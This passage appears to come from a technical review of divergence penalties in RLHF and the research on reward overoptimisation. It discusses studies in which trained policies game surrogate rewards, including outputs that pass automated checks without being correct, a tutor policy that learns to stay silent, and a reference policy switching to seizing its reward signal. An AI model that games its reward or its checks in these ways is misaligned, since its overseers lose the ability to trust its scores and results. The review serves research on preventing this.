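| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
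| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. Switching from actions to occupancy raised the return by about 25, while switching from KL to chi-squared changed it by less than 2. In the pandemic simulator, too, penalties on actions barely changed the return. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the gridworld.

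The occupancy rows in the table compare situations and actions together. Penalising situations alone sometimes reversed the order of KL and chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, KL on situations reached −10.24 and chi-squared reached −10.68. In the traffic simulator, KL reached −1.34 and chi-squared reached −2.18.

In the language-model experiment, where action and occupancy penalties coincide, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters against a reward model with 70 million, and used a reward model with 8 billion as the gold standard. The reference policy had a gold-standard score of 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 (standard deviation across seeds 0.27), and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 (0.07).

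The difference in median score is small, but chi-squared was more reliable. GPT-4o-mini chose the chi-squared models' answers over the reference's 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the seed. For the KL models, the range was 12% to 54%. Chi-squared also beat the reference's gold score at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, compared with two for KL.

However, Laidlaw and colleagues implemented KL by adding the k3 estimator to the training loss. Tang and Munos showed that this penalises KL in the opposite direction from the usual one when the samples come from the current policy. By the same calculation, the chi-squared term used by Laidlaw and colleagues penalises half the chi-squared divergence plus that opposite-direction KL. The experiment therefore shows that adding chi-squared to the opposite-direction penalty helped, but not how chi-squared compares with KL in the usual direction.

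### Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and diversity

*Forward KL* is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the reference. It becomes large when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference often produces. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far both distributions are from their average. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists f′ as −1/ρ for forward KL and log(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) for Jensen–Shannon.

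The derivatives of the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties level off as the ratio grows. Under forward KL, the marginal penalty for raising a ratio never rises more than β above its value at a ratio of 1. For Jensen–Shannon, the limit is 0.69β. KL and chi-squared set a ceiling on the ratio that depends only on R/β, but forward KL and Jensen–Shannon set no such ceiling for a rare output whose score is high enough.

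Forward KL strongly protects outputs that the reference already produces. Each output keeps at least 1/(1 + R/β) of its reference probability. When R/β = 10, this minimum is about 9%, compared with 0.005% under the usual KL penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, an output's probability can fall to zero.

In the four-response example, policies with the same surrogate score of 1.84 have very different distributions under the three penalties:

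| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 42% | 25% | 10% | 23% | −0.70 |
| KL | 24% | 32% | 29% | 16% | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared | 0% | 28% | 69% | 3% | 1.50 |

Forward KL keeps A, the response with the lowest score, at 42%. The policy then has to return D more often to reach the same average score. At its best β, forward KL reaches a true value of only 0.54 here, and Jensen–Shannon reaches 0.56. Forward KL would make more sense if A were a style or viewpoint that the surrogate undervalues and the designers want to keep.

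The *α-divergences* include several of these cases. In one common convention, the marginal penalty at a ratio ρ is (ρ^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1). This gives forward KL at α = 0, the usual KL in the limit as α approaches 1, and half of chi-squared at α = 2. Raising α strengthens the restraint on outputs that become much more common and weakens the protection of those that become rare.

Experiments on the choice of divergence go back at least to 2023, when Wang and colleagues combined DPO with other f-divergences. Wu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the choice can affect diversity, and note that it gave no theoretical guarantee.

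Wu and colleagues' own theory covers training that collects new comparisons as it goes. Their bounds depend partly on how much an output's probability changes when its estimated score changes slightly. Under KL, a small error in the score changes the density ratio by the same percentage whatever the ratio is. When the ratio is 100, the same error has 100 times as much effect under forward KL as under KL, and 1/201 as much under a mixture of KL and the full chi-squared divergence. The constants in the bounds are accordingly 1 for KL, less than 1 for the mixture and at least 1 for forward KL.

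Wu and colleagues measure the gap between a policy and the best policy for its own penalised objective. That objective differs for each divergence, so these constants don't rank the divergences by true value. A policy can come very close to the best solution of an objective that is too cautious. In their simulations, which had ten possible actions and a simple linear reward, the mixture gave a smaller gap than KL.

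### When KL is good enough

The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters if the policy stays close to the reference. For density ratios near 1, KL is approximately half of chi-squared, and if every ratio is within 10% of 1, KL differs from that half by less than 4%. In the four-response example, the two penalties gave the same true value to two decimal places at β = 3. Any other restraint that keeps the policy close, such as a short training run, therefore reduces the difference between the penalties.

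The chi-squared penalty can be far too strict about harmless changes. One example is the earlier policy that opens every answer with a greeting the reference used once in a thousand answers. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers this policy's objective by 0.35 points, and the chi-squared penalty lowers it by 25. If surrogate scores range over a few points, no improvement in the answers could make up for a 25-point loss, and the policy would have to use the greeting much less often.

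Long texts make this problem worse. A text's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small increases at each token multiply into a very large ratio. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the text becomes about 17,000 times as likely, while its log ratio is only 9.8. A KL divergence of K nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least exp(K) − 1, so the budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used would correspond to chi-squared divergences of at least 402 and 22,025.

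Such large ratios are also hard to estimate, because a few samples can dominate the average. In their simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Without the clipping, training failed with numerical errors. The log ratio in the KL penalty varies much less between samples.

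## When does staying close fail to protect?

The guarantees for a KL penalty assume that the surrogate's errors are not too extreme under the reference policy, and that this policy is worth staying near. If either assumption is false, a policy can have a small divergence from the reference and a high surrogate score without any gain on the true objective.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a well-known example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if surrogate scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

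Their construction moves a little probability onto very high scores. Suppose scores average zero under the reference. Pick a constant c and a high threshold t, scale up the outputs that score above t until their total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Those outputs all score more than t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

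where P(score > t) is the probability under the reference. The first factor shrinks as t rises, and the logarithm grows as scores above t become rarer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. The table gives the exact divergence for c = 1 and three kinds of tail. The average score rises by about 1 or more in every case.

| Threshold t | KL if P(score > t) = 1/t³ | KL with an exponential tail | KL with a normal tail |
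|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

In the bottom left cell, the policy returns an extreme output once in a thousand attempts and the reference does so once in a billion, but the two otherwise behave alike. The same result holds for language models. If a policy scales the reference's probability for each text by a factor that depends only on the text's score, the divergence between the policy and the reference equals the divergence between their score distributions.

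Increasing β does not help when the score s has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy. The formula for the optimal policy π* holds only if the reference's average of exp(s/β) is finite. With such a tail, the average is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The true value gains almost nothing from this. If it has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ, its average can change by at most σ√(2K), which is 0.16σ at a divergence K of 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the surrogate score grows without limit while the true value stays where it was under the reference. This is milder than the name implies, since the policy ends up about as good as the reference. If the true value is heavy-tailed too, KL places no useful limit on how far its average can move.

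*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same result, originally said that watching such a policy's actions might never reveal the problem. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn them, and that scores large enough to change the policy should stand out as outliers. The reply accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that future training methods might reinforce behaviour without producing a visible record of scores.

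### Light tails help if errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that favours the penalty. Suppose the surrogate score is the true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The formula for π* shows why. It multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. At a given β, the policy therefore has the same average true value as it would with a perfect surrogate. The error wastes some of the divergence, but it does not lower the true value. (This argument needs tails thin enough for an optimum to exist at every β.)

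Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on quality, so a policy optimised for high-error outputs also picks up features that make them bad. Error also depends on quality in the four-response example, where the only overrated response is the worst. The scores in that example never exceed 6, so heavy tails are not involved.

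The assumption that the surrogate's error is independent of the true value V is hard to weaken. Suppose V is standard normal, and the surrogate is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. The surrogate is then unbiased at every value of V, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the true value stops rising under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because within the noisy range a higher true value still makes a high score more likely.

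### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

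Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study also used an automated search for texts that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only about 0.02 points, whereas the heavy-tail construction requires a large gain from a small divergence.

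The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't exclude a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores also only suggest light-tailed errors, although the errors could be heavy-tailed only if the true reward were too and the two cancelled out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Heavy tails therefore look like a poor explanation of the overoptimisation seen so far. They may matter more when the reward depends on open-ended real-world outcomes, such as profit.

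### Bounding the score or the density ratio

Bounding the scores prevents this failure. If scores span a range R, a policy with divergence K can raise the average score by at most R√(K/2), which is 0.08R at 0.013 nats. The bound has to apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that if a bounded function applies only to the average score, the average soon gets close to its ceiling, and the best way to improve the objective further is to reduce the divergence. That favours the policy that behaves like the reference except for a few extreme outputs.

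Clipping can also create a new error. A trading system with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to distinguish between them.

Another remedy is a penalty that grows faster with the density ratio. The policy in the bottom left cell of the table has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. Zhang and colleagues study the *Rényi divergence* of order α. For α above 1, it equals log(E[r^(α − 1)]) / (α − 1), where r is the density ratio and E is the average under the policy. At order 2, this is log(1 + χ²), or 6.9 for this policy. They prove that any fixed Rényi budget keeps the surrogate gain finite for a class of heavy tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), with θ below 1. However, their bound on the gain does not shrink to zero as the budget does, and it applies to the surrogate score, not the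 true value.

The experiments made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but followed the surrogate more closely with higher-order Rényi penalties. Extra caution may explain part of this difference, because β was 1 throughout and the Rényi divergence of any policy grows with the order.

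Theory for KL penalties still leaves the case of heavy-tailed noise open. The guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assume light-tailed noise, and the paper lists heavy tails as future work.

### A reference that only imitates the trusted policy

A language model's reference policy is a learned imitation of human writers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy close to the imitation need not be close to the writers, though designers who trust those writers may hope it is.

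Suppose a person never insults customers, and a model trained to imitate them insults one customer in a thousand. The KL divergence of the person from the model is 0.001 nats, so the imitation is almost perfect by the usual training loss. A policy that also insults one customer in a thousand has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. A policy that insults every customer is only 6.9 nats from the model.

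More data would lower the model's probability of insults in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any such program can be modified by adding an instruction to switch, once event E happens, to a strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so no data can have changed their relative weight. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the imitator still gives the switch a probability of about 2^−Δ. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by about Δ × log 2 nats, or 14 nats for 20 bits.

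The theorem bounds this divergence by the lengths of the programs needed to describe the reward, the event and a number related to the target reward, plus a constant. The bound covers the policy's whole future, however long, and does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

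The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because a system can get it only by taking control of its own reward signal. The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral.

Mixtral generated a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning generated the teacher's side. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the trained policy's design limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

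With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so further empty turns added little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time.

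Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token therefore does not rule out a permanent change in behaviour, as with the per-action penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators.

Making an event with a probability of one in 22,026 certain adds 10 nats of divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, and infer that the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. The experiment also does not separate the effects of a flawed reference from those of a flawed reward, since sentiment was a poor measure of good teaching. It does show that a policy can switch a language model into a simple, repetitive pattern with little divergence.

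### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If one plausible hypothesis gives an insult a probability of 0.001 and another gives it zero, the reference gives it zero. Any policy with a finite divergence from the reference must then avoid the insult.

If the threshold for plausibility is low enough, the true description of the person is very likely to be among the plausible hypotheses. When it is, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The policy's divergence from the reference is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget for the first also limits the second.

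The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a human to decide. An earlier theorem shows that, for the imitator on its own, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests for help become rare. This may happen slowly, since the theorem still allows a request rate of about 1% after a million steps. Extra caution could also rule out useful behaviour that no person would have shown. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

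### A reference that is too confident

A learned reference can also give unfamiliar actions too little probability. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots. They fitted a neural network to a few expert demonstrations to predict a bell curve of actions for each situation. The curve became much narrower in situations far from the demonstrations, when it should have become wider because the network had little data to go on there.

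If the policy's and reference's curves have the same standard deviation σ₀ but their means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.01/(2σ₀²). That is 0.5 nats for σ₀ = 0.1 and 50 nats for σ₀ = 0.01. The reference's curves are narrowest where it has the least data, so the penalty is strongest there and pulls the policy towards a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by narrowing a reference's curves while keeping its average actions fixed. The divergence and the training gradients grew enormously, and performance stalled or collapsed.

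Neither setting a minimum width nor averaging several networks solved the problem. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. On a door-opening task, they gave several references the same average actions and varied only the widths. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's widths succeeded almost every time, while those trained with widths from neural networks never succeeded more than about 20% of the time. The Gaussian process took more computing time. On another task, it increased the length of a training epoch from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points, and to 47 with 15,000.

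Rudner and colleagues' remedy widens the reference in unfamiliar situations, while Cohen and colleagues' remedy removes probability there. The remedies differ because their designers trust the reward to different degrees. Rudner and colleagues' robots could explore and were rewarded for actually completing the task, so freedom away from the data helped them learn. With a learned surrogate, the same freedom would let the policy move to outputs that the surrogate may overrate.

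### Errors that the reference already makes

Even a well-fitted reference can often produce outputs that the surrogate wrongly rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this problem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer. They call an accepted but incorrect answer a *hack*, and assume that the check accepts every correct answer.

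A KL penalty limits how much the frequency of hacks can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with divergence K from the reference produces hacks at a rate within √(K/2) of the reference's rate. At 0.02 nats, the rate can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points.

Every accepted answer to a prompt has the same score, so the formula for π* multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and hacks by the same factor. Suppose the reference's answers are 59% correct, 1% hacks and 40% rejected. With β = 0.5, the optimum has 90% correct answers and 1.5% hacks. If the reference instead has 30% correct answers and 30% hacks, the optimum has 46% of each. The penalty keeps hacks rare if they are rare in the reference, but it never lowers their share of the accepted answers.

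Training without a divergence penalty can raise the share of accepted answers that are hacks. In simulations with a small set of possible answers, Moya and colleagues started every run with two-thirds of answers accepted. When hacks made up 10% of those answers, training raised both acceptance and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, and checked only the last two digits of its answers. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model began with a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

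More monitoring of the same training data cannot guarantee a solution. Two worlds could differ only in which accepted answers are correct, so that the hacks in one are the correct answers in the other. The check accepts the same answers in both, and training produces the same record of answers, scores and gradients. Any rule that uses only this record therefore makes the same update in both worlds, and an update that makes hacks rarer in one makes correct answers rarer in the other. This applies to a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference.

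This is a worst-case result over every possible assignment of correctness. A person or program that can tell good answers from bad ones by reading them has information that the theorem excludes. Moya and colleagues add such information through audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. They adjust each update to make the hacks found by the audits less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. They compared training with and without audits, so the results do not show how much a stronger KL penalty would have helped.

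Each failure occurs because a different assumption is false. The KL bound needs a limit on extreme errors, which heavy-tailed errors violate. With a learned imitator, the bound still holds, but relative to the imitator rather than the person the designers trust. An overconfident reference is a poor guide in the unfamiliar situations where the penalty is strongest. When hacks are common from the start, the penalty still limits how far the optimiser moves from the reference, but the assumption that the reference rarely makes harmful errors is false.

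## What happens to true performance as the optimiser moves away from the data?

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies, each with a different penalty strength, against an early version of their reward model. They asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Policies that had moved a short way from the supervised model wrote better summaries. Weaker penalties let the policies move further, and the reward model predicted continued improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

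Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of the labellers, so they could measure many such curves and fit formulas to them.

### Two fitted laws

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they kept 10% of these for testing. They used the rest to train surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each surrogate, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

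The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. This β is not the penalty strength, which is called the "penalty weight" below.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself. But they chose the best-of-n law using results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted new results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

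The law for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but it made predictions of the scores at larger distances substantially worse. The paper found no satisfactory formula for the surrogate's own score.

### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The peak gold score is therefore

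α²/(4β), at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²)

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance of the peak, not its height.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The peak gold score is

β × exp(α/β − 1), at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2)

Halving β in the best-of-n law doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning law is more sensitive to β, since lowering it by only a quarter, from α/3 to α/4, doubles the height of the peak and multiplies the divergence by 7.4.

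Measuring each curve relative to its own peak removes the constants. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gold score, as a fraction of its maximum, is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence relative to the peak's | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
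| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Far beyond it, best-of-n loses its gains sooner, and both laws eventually predict a policy worse than the initial one.

### Reward model, data and policy size

Larger surrogates gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every surrogate size, while β fell as the surrogate grew. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to errors outside the surrogate's training distribution, so they interpret its fall as greater robustness there.

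More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The constants varied less regularly with data than with model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the curve depends on the number of comparisons.

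Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it did not exploit the surrogate noticeably sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between surrogate and gold scores was almost the same. With only two sizes, the comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

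They also used the law to predict the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the surrogate during optimisation. Suppose k rounds cover equal distances, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under these assumptions, true performance after k rounds peaks k times as far away and k times as high. This scaling can't continue indefinitely, because a better policy has less left to gain. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

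### Why KL cannot compare different optimisers

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak. Lambert puts the difference at about a factor of ten in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. When scores are normally distributed, best-of-n gets nearly the highest score possible for its divergence, while reinforcement learning also makes changes that increase KL without affecting the score.

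A divergence of 10 nats can therefore mean heavy optimisation for best-of-n but light optimisation for reinforcement learning, so a KL budget tuned for one method does not transfer to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the surrogate score rather than against KL. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between the scores, but its gold score peaked higher.

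### Does a KL penalty improve the trade-off?

All the reinforcement-learning results so far come from runs without a KL penalty towards the initial policy. Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty weight, using a policy and a surrogate of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a heavier penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty left the gold score about the same but raised the surrogate score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early.

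This is consistent with the theory. The penalised optimum has the highest possible *surrogate* score for its divergence, but in the four-response example best-of-16 had a much higher true value at the same divergence. The earlier guarantees depend on the size of the divergence, and they hold equally whether a penalty or early stopping limited it.

A penalty can still be useful even if it only acts like early stopping. It can hold the policy at a moderate distance however long training runs, so engineers don't have to choose when to stop.

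Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also do not know why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which still applied in the runs without a penalty, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Lambert's textbook takes the opposite view, that a heavier penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but may need more training steps. Testing this claim requires comparing policies at the same KL distance, not just showing that a penalty improves the final policy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the surrogate score and improved the win rate, but stopping sooner could have had the same effect.

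Two other results suggest that the curve can move. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If every round reached its optimum, i rounds would give the same policy as one run with the original reference and a penalty i times weaker. In the experiment, lowering the penalty on this schedule beat a fixed penalty, but resets did better still, even though the two methods had the same optimum in theory. More training between resets also gave a better gold score for the same KL.

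Dai and colleagues tried a KL penalty with several weights and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the policy was close to its starting point. Their own method, which discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data, avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences. So the gold score at a given divergence depends on which outputs the policy has moved towards.

### The 2026 sweep of penalty weights

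In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers. They used its scores to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

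With judges that did not reason, most policies eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, as in the earlier study.

Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, using the largest non-reasoning judge, which has 14 billion parameters. They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and report similar reward hacking at every weight, which they describe as consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding.

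Their account says that policies got high scores from the training judge when the weight was *larger* than 0.01, which is puzzling because a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. "Larger" is probably a slip for "smaller", in which case the heavier penalties held down the surrogate score without preventing the hacking. If "larger" is correct, even the heaviest penalties were too weak to stop the policy from maximising its surrogate score.

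The sweep is good evidence that adding a modest KL penalty to a standard GRPO run may not prevent reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about KL penalties in general, because it compares penalty weights rather than policies at equal divergence. If the training code used the common k3 estimator in the loss, the same weights might also have had more effect with the correct gradient.

### The best checkpoint or the last one

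Many studies report that a penalty helps enormously, which seems to conflict with these results. Much of the difference comes from which policy they take from the unpenalised run for comparison. That run may reach a good policy early and then get worse for the rest of training. If researchers compare its last policy with a penalised one, the measured benefit depends on how long they let the run continue after its peak.

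In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the policy trained with the best KL penalty had a gold score 7.65 points higher than the unpenalised policy at the end of its run. But the unpenalised run started from the reference policy, so its best checkpoint scored at least as high as that policy, and the penalty's advantage over that checkpoint is at most 0.44 points.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse the ranking of two judges. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared pairs of responses. They rated the policies with a larger judge on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a single score. Two of the training judges reasoned before answering, but only one was fine-tuned for the task. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501, while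 the policy trained with the other judge had a lower peak but ended at 542.

A practical reason to report the last checkpoint is that finding the best one requires the gold score, which engineers do not have when they train a real system. But researchers often use the gold score to choose the penalty weight too. A fair comparison would use it for both choices or for neither.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison, because it uses a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With Llama2-7B and a standard reward model, GPT-4 rated early stopping above training with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy too much. A different penalty weight might have changed the result, but the experiment shows that early stopping can be a strong alternative when no gold score is available.

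### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on summarising Reddit posts with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the data set. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline didn't require repeated training on the same examples.

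The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO overoptimised less than DPO, and showed little or no overoptimisation with the largest model. The methods may differ because DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula.

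Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss not determining how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite preferences. The loss is minimised whenever training changes the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor. If they were equally likely to begin with, a policy that gives each a probability of one half is optimal, but so is a policy that almost always returns the third response, which appears in no comparison, as long as the first two remain equally likely.

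In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. This supports the explanation but does not prove that the same mechanism caused the decline in the summarisation models.

The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied scores in ranking preference pairs had much relation to the win rate. For IPO they were weakly related to it, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the win rate.

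### Measurements with people and stronger judges

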